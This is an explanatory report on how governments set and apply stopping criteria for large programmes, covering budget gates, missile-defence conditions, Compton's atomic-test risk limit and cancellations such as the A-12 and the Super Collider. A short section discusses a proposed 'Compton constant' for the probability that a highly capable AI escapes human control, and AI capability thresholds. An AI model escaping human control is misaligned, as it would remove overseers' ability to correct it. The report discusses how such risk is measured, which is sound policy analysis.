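A bad review can still change a project considerably. Universal Credit, which combined six welfare payments into one, received an alarming review in February 2013, before it opened to the public. The government halted plans for a national launch, and the head of the reviewing body, the Major Projects Authority, spent 13 weeks redesigning the programme. The welfare department wrote off tens of millions of pounds of software and began building a replacement while it ran a small pilot on the old version. Universal Credit reached the whole country years late, but it handled well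 over a million new claims in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. Its outcome was "reached and restructured", and the restructuring seems to have been worthwhile.

### The NHS National Programme for IT

The National Programme for IT, launched in 2002, was supposed to give every patient in England's National Health Service (NHS) an electronic care record by 2010. The government divided England into five regions and signed contracts worth about £6.2 billion in 2003 and 2004, mostly with a few large companies.

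The programme had regular gateway reviews, but they were confidential at the time, so Parliament could not use them to question ministers. The public warnings came from the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending:

- In 2006 it put the programme's total cost at £12.4 billion, including what local hospitals would spend. It was fairly positive about progress.
- In 2008 it reported that the care records would take until 2014–15, about four years longer than planned.
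- In May 2011 it concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records so far had not been value for money, and that it had no grounds for confidence in the remaining £4.3 billion.

The government had already abandoned the programme's central idea by the time of the 2011 report. The coalition that took office in May 2010 announced in September of that year that hospitals would choose their own systems. The Major Projects Authority then reviewed the programme and found that it could not meet its original aims. Ministers cited the review in September 2011 when they said they would dismantle the programme faster.

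I would code the programme as "stopped for another reason". The review gave ministers a justification for ending it and probably hastened that decision, but the change of government and of policy came first. Earlier reviews had found serious delays, but the programme continued.

The NHS programme was also stopped only in part. The NHS kept several working parts, including its secure network and X-ray storage system. It also kept paying for care records under a contract with the supplier CSC, because officials feared that terminating the contract might cost more than completing it. In 2013 a parliamentary committee reported that the programme's forecast total cost was £9.8 billion. A review gate is of limited use if the government has already signed contracts that cost as much to terminate as to complete.

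### A fixed budget that "may" trigger a reset

In June 2025 the British government announced new rules for government projects that cost more than £10 billion and take over ten years. These are typically in defence, transport and energy. Computing projects at their current scale would not qualify, but the rules show how the government now thinks about stopping criteria.

Once ministers decide to build, they set a fixed capital budget for the whole project, including an allowance for risk. If forecasts exceed that budget, a "fundamental reset" may follow. In a reset, a panel of senior officials advises the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the responsible minister, who decide on the project's scope, its budget, and whether and how to continue. The limit triggers a decision but does not cap spending, because the ministers who set the budget can raise it. The Office for Value for Money describes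 no default if they fail to decide.

The HS2 railway shows that a reset may do little to fix a project's problems. By June 2025 it had been through three resets and more than five reviews. The estimated cost of its first phase, at constant prices, rose from £20.5 billion in 2012 to between £54 billion and £66 billion in 2024. A reset is itself expensive, since HS2 was spending about £20 million a day.

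A less prominent part of the same reforms may do more. While a project is in development, the Treasury will hold back the money for each new stage until ministers approve that stage, so the project will run out of funds unless they decide to continue it. These gates come before construction, like the one that stopped NASA's GEMS telescope, but the government has not yet shown that it will refuse money to a project it wants.

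### Two research drives from the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted computers that could use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. It planned to develop basic techniques in the first stage, small working systems in the second, and a full prototype in the third. It spent about ¥54 billion in total.

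The stages let the planners narrow the project's aims over time, and they dropped much of the early ambition to build machines that understood speech and pictures. But the plan did not specify a result that would end the project at the close of a stage. By the time the project had run through all three stages and built its parallel machines, ordinary computers had improved so much that few people wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

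A strict test at the end of the second stage might not have helped, because the researchers were making technical progress while cheaper general-purpose machines were catching up. Thornley and Crowley (2018), in *Developing the capability to terminate IT projects*, point out that a project can meet its targets for time, cost and function and still stop being worth finishing. A gate that measures only the project's own progress will not detect this. The Fifth Generation project falls outside the outcome scale because it had no limit to reach.

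The US Strategic Computing programme started in 1983, partly in response to Japan. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about $1 billion over a decade on chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence. It tied the research to military applications, including a robot vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and systems to help commanders manage battles. Each application had a timetable of increasingly difficult demonstrations.

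The robot vehicle is the most revealing case because it was stopped despite meeting the technical targets set for its demonstrations. It followed roads by itself at increasing speeds between 1985 and 1987, but DARPA began winding it down in 1988. Budgets were tight, and the new managers of the agency's computing office doubted that the work would lead to general advances in machine intelligence. DARPA moved the rest of its computing effort towards high-performance machines, and Strategic Computing gradually lost its separate identity. Both the vehicle and the wider programme count as "stopped for another reason".

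### DARPA's quantum gates

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, announced in 2024, has much clearer exit points. It aims to find out whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 worth more than it costs to build and run. A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in a reasonable time.

| Stage | What the company must do | Maximum payment |
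|---|---|---|
| A, six months | Describe a plausible design | $1 million |
| B, one year | Produce a detailed research plan, with its risks | $15 million |
| C | Let government experts test its hardware and claims | $300 million |

About 18 companies entered stage A in 2025, and that November DARPA announced that 11 had moved to stage B. The other seven or so could still move up later, so they don't yet count as failures. When DARPA decides not to advance a company, that company's funding counts as "reached and stopped", but the initiative continues.

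The gates come early, and a company can receive at most $16 million, about 5 per cent of the total on offer, before stage C. By contrast, GAO found that the Pentagon spent an average of more than five years and $450 million on each large information system before setting a baseline for it.

An exit also need not be permanent. In an earlier DARPA programme with the same purpose, three companies started and two, Microsoft and PsiQuantum, reached the final phase in February 2025. The third, Atom Computing, entered the new initiative two months later and was among the 11 companies that reached stage B. Officials can reject a promising company more easily when it can return later.

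### Does software hide a breach?

Progress on a computer system is harder to see than progress on a ship, because a half-finished system can look much like one that will never work. ECSS is good evidence that this delays the discovery of an overrun.

Managers of large defence projects often use a method called earned value, which compares the budgeted cost of completed work with its actual cost. If a contractor has completed work budgeted at $80 million but has spent $100 million, it is $20 million over budget. According to Bliss, the early ECSS records listed the two figures as equal in every period. Those records would have shown no overrun however badly the work was going. The programme office eventually judged the method ineffective and dropped it from the contract.

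ECSS also had no approved baseline. *Expeditionary Combat Support System* (Aronin, Bailey and colleagues, 2011) reports that GAO put the programme's cost growth at 75 per cent and the programme manager put it at 34 per cent, because they made different assumptions about risk. Both figures are well above 25 per cent, but neither was official. ECSS instead breached the five-year deadline, which could be checked from dates alone.

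Software projects can also easily stay within budget by delivering less. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016) reports that, as of 2015, the median growth of its large information systems over their original estimates was only 1 per cent in total funding and five months in schedule. It suggests that managers may have been changing what the systems would do to fit the money and time available, but there were no central data to test this. If managers were doing this, many systems in trouble would never have breached a cost limit.

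Poor visibility explains only part of the delay in cancelling ECSS. Senior officials knew enough to consider cancellation in 2009 and 2010. After the better data arrived in September 2011, the Air Force still took 14 months to recommend cancellation. Bliss defends some of that time, arguing that the department needed compelling evidence before it ended a programme the Air Force depended on.

### Does competition make it easier to stop?

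Competition for the original contract did little to help the Air Force leave ECSS. Two losing bidders, SAP and IBM, challenged the awards, delaying the programme by 11 months. Soon after choosing Oracle, the Air Force found that the company's three software packages would be harder to combine than expected. It discussed ending the contract and holding a new competition, but that would have meant more delay and perhaps more legal challenges, and it kept going.

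The NHS programme had several suppliers working at once. Accenture gave up its regions in 2006 and CSC took them over, and the NHS ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. Having other suppliers helped the programme continue after these departures, so competition can make it easier to drop a supplier without helping a government cancel the project.

The quantum initiative is designed to drop companies that fall short. DARPA judges each company against the same goal, not against the others, so all or none could pass. Even if every company failed, DARPA would have answered its question, and the officials in charge would not have to admit that their programme had been a mistake. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for risky research, also ends individual projects that miss their milestones. A government replacing its payroll system cannot drop a failing project as easily, because it still has to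 pay its staff.

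## Have conditions about performance or safety held better than conditions about cost?

There is little reason to think they have. The United States deployed no nationwide missile defence while Presidents Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton had conditions for doing so, but there were other obstacles too. George W. Bush ordered deployment in 2002, six days after a failed test. The best-known safety condition comes from the atomic bomb project. The physicist Arthur Compton supposedly would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded three in a million. That number comes from a 1959 magazine interview, and it is doubtful that anyone calculated it.

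Performance is harder to judge than cost. An auditor can find a cost overrun by comparing two sums of money, but to find out whether a weapon works, somebody must choose a test, decide how realistic to make it, and say how many successes are enough. Safety is even harder to judge if the feared accident has never happened, because there is no failure rate to measure. Also, the people who understand the danger best usually work on the project.

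Performance and safety conditions have one advantage, because the default when a programme fails them is usually to wait. A missile defence that fails its condition stays in research, whereas a weapon that exceeds its cost limit already has contracts and a workforce.

### The Nitze criteria

In 1983 Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. Paul Nitze, his arms control adviser, set out three conditions for deploying the results in a speech in February 1985:

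- The defence must be effective.
- It must be survivable, meaning able to withstand an attack on itself.
- It must be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence must cost less than adding enough missiles or countermeasures to overcome it.

Suppose the Soviet Union could add ten warheads for $200 million. A defence would fail the third test if the new interceptors needed to stop them cost $300 million, and pass if they cost $150 million. Reagan's officials acknowledged that this comparison of costs was a test of whether the defence would start an arms race. The survivability test addressed the danger that an enemy might strike first at a vulnerable defence in a crisis.

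Reagan adopted the criteria on 30 May 1985 in a secret directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (White House, 1985). He wrote that defences would be desirable "only if they are survivable and cost-effective at the margin", and did not list effectiveness separately. The directive's main purpose was to control how officials talked about SDI, and it required them to clear speeches and articles in advance. Nitze described the criteria in much the same way in his memoir. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes him as saying they were guidance for officials who would be "talking, lecturing, and testifying".

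Congress gave the criteria legal force that November. Its defence law for 1986 barred the government from deploying any SDI system until the President had certified that it was survivable and cost-effective at the margin, and until Congress had passed another law authorising the money. As written, this was stricter than the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires only the Defense Secretary's certification.

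The President would still have had a lot of freedom in making that judgement, because the third test depended on what it would cost the Soviet Union to respond, and estimates of that cost differed enormously. One Soviet source put the cost of countermeasures at 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of the defence. *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, argued that most countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics believed. A president who wanted to certify a system could have found experts to support the decision.

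Supporters soon pushed for early deployment. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* records Caspar Weinberger, the Defense Secretary, asking Reagan to approve deployment in phases. By comparing the first phase to the foundation of a house, Weinberger invited Reagan to judge an early system by what it might become, which would have made any test easier to pass.

No president made the certification. The technology was far from ready, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union banned nationwide defences. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Clinton administration closed SDI in 1993, after the government had spent about $30 billion. SDI therefore counts as "stopped for another reason".

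The criteria may still have made early deployment harder by giving opponents a standard that Reagan had endorsed. Nitze admitted in his memoir that he had thought American technology at the time could not meet the cost test. He defended the test by arguing that a breakthrough was possible and could help in arms negotiations. Some critics suspected that he wanted to trade SDI for Soviet concessions.

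Costlow, a former Pentagon official, argues that the cost test should never have become a veto. An aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion and an enemy could probably sink one with something much cheaper, but nobody cancels carriers for that reason. Using the test also means assuming that the enemy knows the true costs and can afford to respond. These are good objections to using it against a small country such as North Korea, but they are weaker against the Soviet Union, which had the money and the factories to build more missiles.

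### Clinton's four tests

By the late 1990s American officials were more worried about a handful of missiles from North Korea than about a Soviet attack. In July 1999 Clinton signed a law making it national policy to deploy an effective missile defence "as soon as is technologically possible". The next day he said the law was not a final decision to deploy. According to the Arms Control Association, he would decide in summer 2000 on four grounds: whether the technology was ready, how serious the threat was, what the system would cost, and how it would affect overall national security, including arms control.

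Clinton set the tests, and he alone would judge whether they were met. None of them included a number, and reporters listed them differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Shelves Missile Defense* leaves out the threat and counts diplomacy and arms control as separate tests.

The technical evidence was poor. The first attempt to hit a target in space succeeded in October 1999, but the second failed in January 2000. The third failed on 7 July because the "kill vehicle" that was supposed to hit the target never separated from its rocket.

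On 1 September Clinton left the decision to the next president. The official White House statement, *National Missile Defense* (2000), described the programme as promising and affordable enough to continue, but concluded that too little was known about how well it would work. Clinton also acknowledged that decoys, such as balloons released alongside a warhead, might defeat the system, a problem Pentagon officials had largely dismissed until then.

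It is hard to tell how much the technology test mattered, because there were also political reasons to delay. Russia opposed changing the ABM Treaty, and several NATO allies were uneasy. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton NMD Decision Welcomed Abroad, Reactions at Home Are Mixed* reports that 31 Democratic senators had demanded in July that Clinton take no steps towards deployment. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy* argues that the 1999 law had already committed the country to deployment and that technology was not the real reason for waiting.

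One hit in three attempts gave Clinton good reason to wait, whatever else influenced him. Waiting was also easy, since testing continued and he didn't have to cancel anything. The closest label is "reached and stopped", though only the move to deployment stopped, and only for 27 months.

### The 2002 decision

Bush had campaigned for missile defence, and in December 2001 he gave the six months' notice required to leave the ABM Treaty. In a test on 11 December 2002, the kill vehicle again failed to separate from its rocket. Six days later, Bush announced that the first interceptors would go into service in 2004.

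The technical record was better than in 2000. Four intercepts in a row had succeeded before the latest failure, and the total was now five hits in eight attempts. But engineers had planned the tests closely and used a substitute for the rocket that would carry the real interceptor.

Bush did not formally apply Clinton's tests. Leaving the treaty had removed the main arms control objection, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the threat seem more urgent. Clinton's technical standard had required evidence that the whole system worked, whereas Bush was willing to deploy a limited system and improve it later. Costlow points out that nobody would complain about the price of an interceptor that had saved a city, and deploying a limited system can be a reasonable choice if the alternative is no defence at all.

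The programme also escaped most of the Pentagon's ordinary rules. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put it under a new Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from the usual process for setting requirements and passing review gates. Because the system never formally entered full development, it had no approved baseline against which to measure a Nunn-McCurdy breach. Another law requires realistic operational testing before a weapon enters full-rate production, but this did not delay deployment because the agency put the interceptors in place as part of development.

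The first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004. The system has hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests since 1999. Clinton might well have judged it unready if he had still been in office, but he had left no rule requiring anyone to assess whether it was ready.

### Does a condition bind the next government?

A condition binds the next government only if it is difficult to undo. Clinton's tests stated how he would decide, so they lapsed when he left office. Reagan's directive instructed his own officials, and a later president could replace it. The 1985 law was stronger because it applied to any president, but Congress repealed it in the mid-1990s.

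The ABM Treaty was the strongest barrier to deployment and lasted 30 years, but Bush could withdraw from it without the consent of Russia or Congress. The Concorde treaty, which had no exit clause, kept a new British government in a project it wanted to abandon.

Cost conditions may have survived changes of government better than conditions about performance or safety. The Nunn-McCurdy Act and NASA's 30 per cent rule have both lasted through several such changes, and they apply to every programme above a certain size. They rarely stop a programme, but they still bind a new president who has different priorities. The missile defence conditions applied to a single controversial programme, so its supporters had a strong reason to remove them once they had the votes.

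### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, wondered whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make other nuclei fuse, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who was running the bomb research in Chicago.

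Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the number to a much later article, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in March 1959. In Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, gave no number and described a stricter condition, which required the physicists to reach a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea.

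Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about it through a colleague. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he probably did give the figure and regarded three in a million as roughly the most risk worth taking. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equates to an expected toll of nearly 7,000 deaths.

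Compton probably could not have stopped the first test, Trinity, in July 1945 either. The Army ran the project by then, and General Leslie Groves wanted a result before President Truman began negotiations at Potsdam. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Groves as determined not to postpone the test beyond 16 July. Hours before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world.

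#### What the calculations showed

Emil Konopinski, one of Teller's colleagues, worked out during the war why the atmosphere would not ignite. The fullest surviving account is a Los Alamos National Laboratory report that he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity. The argument runs as follows:

1. For a fire to spread through the air, each newly heated region must produce more energy from fusion than it loses.
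2. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release fast particles, which heat the surrounding air, including its electrons.
3. Hot electrons give off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of the energy escapes.
4. Even if nitrogen reacts far more readily than expected, the losses exceed the gains at every temperature.

The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where energy losses were only about 1.6 times gains. No planned bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the electrons would lose further energy through Compton scattering.

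The physicists had therefore argued that ignition was impossible under the known laws of physics, without estimating a probability. But they admitted a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans.

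The remaining danger in 1945 was a mistake in the argument, and nuclear physicists did make serious mistakes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which produced 15 megatons when its designers expected 6. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the yield.

This makes very small limits hard to use. Suppose one safety argument in a thousand contains a fatal error, and one in a hundred of those errors hides a real catastrophe. The risk is then ten in a million, over three times Compton's limit, even if the calculation puts it at zero.

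### A collider without an agreed limit

Something similar happened in 1999, when the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was preparing to start a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into a different form of matter. A group of physicists reviewed the possibility and found strong theoretical reasons to dismiss the danger. They also used the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

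On some assumptions, that limit was only about one in 10,000, but the physicists described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent and others criticised it, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the government had approved the collider based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again. The collider started in 2000 without incident.

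Kent objects that physicists judged the experiment's risk acceptable without a limit to compare it with, though he does not claim that the experiment was dangerous. He recommends that society agree on limits well before an experiment and involve experts who have no stake in it. He concedes that strict limits might delay or prevent some useful research. But even under a generous limit, someone would have had to explain why one in 10,000 was comfortable.

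### The "Compton constant"

Some AI researchers now use Compton's story as a model. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives Compton's limit as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's article. Tegmark estimated the danger at about 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

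Tegmark argues that it is not enough for companies to say they feel good about their systems, and that a calculation agreed on by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules. Publishing the estimate would at least let outsiders examine its assumptions.

But the history is a poor precedent for a numerical limit. The bomb physicists could use well-tested laws to compare energy gains with losses, and they still produced no probability. Nobody has comparable laws for how a highly capable AI will behave, so two competent teams could reach very different answers. A company that calculated its own constant would also be judging its own project, as the bomb physicists did. AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards or a halt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes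 these thresholds as "largely qualitative".

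## When a large programme is cancelled, what stops it?

Large programmes usually end after the people who approve the money change, or after someone has to sign for an unwelcome extra commitment. Of four well-known programmes that the United States cancelled between 1971 and 2009, only the A-12 attack aircraft ended under a written condition, and its makers fought the government for 23 years over whether that was the real reason. All four had been in trouble long before they were cancelled. Small research projects are easier to stop, and agencies that run hundreds of them routinely stop some. Agencies can also stop projects for the wrong reasons. In October 2025 the US Energy Department gave economic reasons for cancelling projects, but later admitted that it had chosen them by state politics.

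### Four cancellations

| Programme | Ended | Spent by then | Written condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | March 1971 | over $800 million | $750 million ceiling | Reached and waived, then stopped for another reason |
| A-12 attack aircraft | January 1991 | about $3 billion | Default clause in the contract | Reached and stopped, cause disputed |
| Superconducting Super Collider | October 1993 | about $2 billion | None that was binding | Stopped for another reason |
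| Future Combat Systems | June 2009 | about $18 billion | Review due within months | Stopped for another reason |

#### The supersonic airliner

When President Kennedy proposed an American rival to Concorde in June 1963, he told Congress that the government would invest no more than $750 million. He added that the government must be ready to end the programme if the aircraft looked uneconomic or if the manufacturers put in too little of their own money. These were stopping criteria of a sort, but nobody had the job of checking whether they were met, and nothing would happen automatically if they were.

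Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966. By March 1971 the government had spent more than $800 million, exceeding Kennedy's ceiling without any formal decision to lift it. Boeing had not finished either of its two prototypes, and getting them into the air was expected to cost well over $1 billion.

Opposition to the airliner's sonic boom had been growing since the late 1960s. In 1970 the House backed the airliner in a vote that did not record names, but the Senate voted against further money that December. A reform that took effect in January 1971 let House members demand a recorded vote at the same stage, so supporters had to defend their choice to voters who disliked the noise and the cost. On 18 March the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate followed six days later by 51 to 46.

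The margins were so small that almost any influence, including the new voting rule, could have decided the outcome. In May the House narrowly voted to revive the airliner. Boeing then warned that a restart would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate rejected the revival.

#### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics signed a contract to develop it with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and agreed to pay any costs above that themselves. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the Defense Secretary, assured Congress that the programme was sound. Weeks later the companies told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could afford and that the first flight would be late.

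The Navy formally warned the companies in December that they were failing to meet the contract. The companies wanted new terms, which would have required Cheney to approve extraordinary relief on national security grounds. He refused, complaining that nobody could tell him the aircraft's final cost. On 7 January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion.

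The price ceiling was a large part of what stopped the programme. On an ordinary cost-reimbursement contract, the Pentagon could have kept paying while officials argued about a new baseline. Under this contract, continuing would have required a senior official to take responsibility for rescuing two companies from their own losses, when the defence budget was shrinking and an inquiry had just found that Navy managers had passed on overly optimistic reports.

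The companies sued, and the outcome depended on why the programme had ended. They would owe the government money if they had defaulted, but it would owe them money if it had simply changed its mind. A trial judge first ruled that the Navy had acted because the Defense Secretary's office withdrew its support, without properly judging whether the companies were in default. In 1998 he awarded them about $1.2 billion. An appeals court overturned that decision, and later rulings favoured the government.

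In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the courts could not settle the dispute because the companies' defence depended on secret stealth technology, so each side kept the money it already had. In January 2014 the companies settled by agreeing to provide about $400 million in aircraft and credits.

Although the Navy could cite a written condition that its contractors had plainly failed to meet, the case took 23 years to close. A department that saw this might reasonably prefer to cancel "for convenience", pay the contractor's costs and not mention the criterion in the paperwork. Official records would then understate how often a breach led to a cancellation.

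#### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that physicists planned to build in an 87-kilometre tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated $4.4 billion. The Energy Department set a baseline cost of $8.25 billion in 1991, and by 1993 the estimate was around $11 billion.

The department had promised that others would pay about a third of the 1991 figure. Texas committed roughly $1 billion. Foreign governments were supposed to provide $1.7 billion, but India offered only $50 million and Japan, on which the plan largely depended, never made a commitment. In 1990 the House passed a bill that would have capped the federal share at $5 billion and required a fifth of the cost to come from abroad, but it never became law. Its conditions would have given Congress a clear test, which the project would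 probably have failed.

The targets had some influence, since opponents still cited the rising cost and the missing foreign money, but they did not determine when the collider was cancelled. The House voted to cancel it in June 1992, by 232 to 181, and the Senate saved it. A year later, after an election that brought in more than 100 new members and removed a Texan president, the House voted against it by 280 to 150. The Senate tried to save it again, but in October the House rejected the compromise and the Senate gave in, by which time workers had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

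The day before the June 1993 vote on the collider, the House spared NASA's space station by 216 votes to 215. The station's costs had also been rising for years, but its contracts were spread across many more states. About half the states had competed to host the collider, and most of them had much less reason to pay for it once Texas won.

#### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the US Army's plan for a family of light armoured vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on a shared network. Its estimated cost rose from $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion, and one independent Pentagon estimate was above $200 billion.

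In its defence law for 2007, Congress required the Pentagon to review the programme after the preliminary design review. The Pentagon had to judge whether the programme was still needed, its technology mature and its cost affordable, and then recommend continuing, restructuring or ending it. GAO called this the "go/no-go" decision and warned in March 2009 that the Army was unlikely to have the evidence to justify going ahead.

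On 6 April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the vehicles, which were the most expensive part of the programme and were expected to cost $87 billion. The Army finished its design review the following month, and the Pentagon formally ended the programme in June, before the decision that Congress had ordered was due. Gates objected that the designers had relied on good information to make up for thin armour, an assumption that roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had discredited. He also disliked how the contract paid its lead companies.

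The programme therefore never reached its gate review. The approaching review may still have helped Gates, because GAO had assembled the case against the vehicles to prepare for it. But a new president had also just kept Gates in his post and was writing a first budget, which is when an inherited programme is easiest to cancel.

### Why support grows with spending

Economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll offered a general explanation in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They studied six federal attempts to develop commercial technology: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuels from coal, and solar cells.

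In their account, support for a programme changes as the programme grows. Early research costs little and benefits few people, so its support depends on hopes for the technology. Later, when the government starts to build prototypes or demonstration plants, it awards large contracts that give companies, unions and members of Congress a direct interest in continuing. Engineers also learn at this stage whether the technology works and what it will cost, so evidence that could justify stopping tends to arrive when these groups have a reason to resist it.

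The estimated cost of the Clinch River reactor rose from about $700 million in the early 1970s to around $4 billion. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, mainly because the reactor would have encouraged trade in plutonium, but Congress kept it going. By 1983 budget deficits had turned many conservatives against it, and legislators had asked the Energy Department for a plan to raise more money from industry. The Senate rejected the plan and ended the project that October, by 56 votes to 40.

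The space shuttle survived. NASA gave up most of its communications satellite research in 1973, President Reagan cut the solar programme sharply in the 1980s, and Congress ended the synthetic fuels programme after oil prices fell. A limit fixed in advance does not seem to have been decisive in any of the five programmes that ended or shrank.

Cohen and Noll judged four of the six programmes to be failures. They considered the satellites a success and thought the solar cells had made real progress, but the government cut both. Political stopping can therefore pick the wrong programmes as well as being slow, because a useful programme with few supporters is easier to end than a poor one with many. Six cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and Cohen and Noll chose programmes meant to produce commercial products, where private companies may lobby against a government competitor.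 Their theory is also better at explaining why programmes survive than when they end, since it predicts that a half-built collider should be hard to cancel, yet the House cancelled one.

### Thirty unfinished megaprojects

A larger sample suggests similar causes. The 30 infrastructure projects that Juarez Cornelio and colleagues studied include 18 nuclear power plants, six oil and gas projects, a dam, a railway, an airport and the US–Mexico border wall. The researchers used news reports, official websites and industry documents to sort the reasons for each termination into six groups: socio-political, financial, regulatory, environmental, technological and force majeure (an outside event such as a war or a pandemic). They ranked three reasons for each project by importance.

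Counting their combinations gives this pattern:

| Combination of reasons | Projects |
|---|---|
| Socio-political, financial and regulatory | 15 |
| Socio-political, financial and environmental | 7 |
| Socio-political, financial and force majeure | 3 |
| Socio-political, regulatory and force majeure | 2 |
| Other combinations | 3 |

Socio-political opposition appears in all 30 cases and was the main reason in 17. Financial distress, which includes rising costs, appears in 26. Technology appears in only two, the Keystone XL oil pipeline and the Bellefonte nuclear plant. Keystone XL's history is almost entirely political. President Obama rejected it, President Trump approved it, and President Biden revoked the approval in 2021.

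None of the categories is "crossed a limit set in advance". Such limits may still have mattered, because a breached budget would have counted as financial distress. The study also left out projects that ended before construction, including any that failed a review gate, so it doesn't cover the stage at which gates seem to work best.

The study's claim that central governments almost always carry out the termination looks too strong. Private utilities both ordered and abandoned several of the American nuclear plants, as at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina in 2017, after the reactor supplier went bankrupt. "Terminated" projects can also resume, as the border wall has, along with a gas project in Mozambique that an insurgency had halted.

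The sample leaves out projects that survived, so it cannot show which of these pressures causes a cancellation. A researcher could test that by matching each abandoned nuclear plant with a similar one that went into service.

### An agency that stops small projects

The Energy Department's ARPA-E funds risky energy research in awards that average $2.3 million. It has no single large programme to protect, and stopping weak projects is part of its staff's normal work. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to examine how often staff stop projects.

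Before a project starts, its researchers agree technical milestones with a programme director, who reviews their progress every quarter. The director can recommend ending the project, shortening it, cutting its budget or giving it more time and money. Goldstein and Kearney found that staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and did so more in response to poor performance than to strong performance.

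The same two researchers supplied the analysis for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which gives the detailed figures. Directors rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover. Directors rated projects red in 7 per cent of project quarters, and 39 per cent of projects received at least one red rating.

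ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 per cent. That rate is uncertain because the chapter that gives these figures also gives a count of only 234 projects completed by the end of 2015. If the 25 came from that smaller group, the rate would be about 11 per cent.

All but three of the 25 finished on red. This allows a rough comparison with the weapons cost law:

- If 39 per cent of 440 projects had a red quarter, that is about 172 projects, and ending 22 of them gives a rate of 13 per cent.
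- If the total was 234, about 91 had a red quarter, and the rate is 24 per cent.

Between 4 per cent (on the narrowest estimate) and 15 per cent (on the broadest) of critical breaches under the Nunn-McCurdy Act ended in cancellation. ARPA-E's staff therefore stop troubled projects more readily than the Pentagon does, but the gap is smaller than the agency's reputation suggests. Most ARPA-E projects that miss a major milestone continue. The average project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its schedule by half a year, and staff added or deleted milestones in at least 45 per cent of projects.

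No rule terminates a project automatically. The National Academies committee considered what would happen if two red quarters in a row forced a termination, and pointed out that a project might fall behind because its lead scientist was ill. Some projects did recover after consecutive red ratings. But the director who rates a project also recommends what to do about it, so a director who wants to keep a project can rate it yellow.

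#### What makes it easier?

The obvious difference is cost. At the average award size, all 25 terminated projects together come to less than $60 million, about 3 per cent of what the government spent on the collider. Wrongly ending or wrongly continuing one of these projects costs little, so the decision does not need 18 months of reviews.

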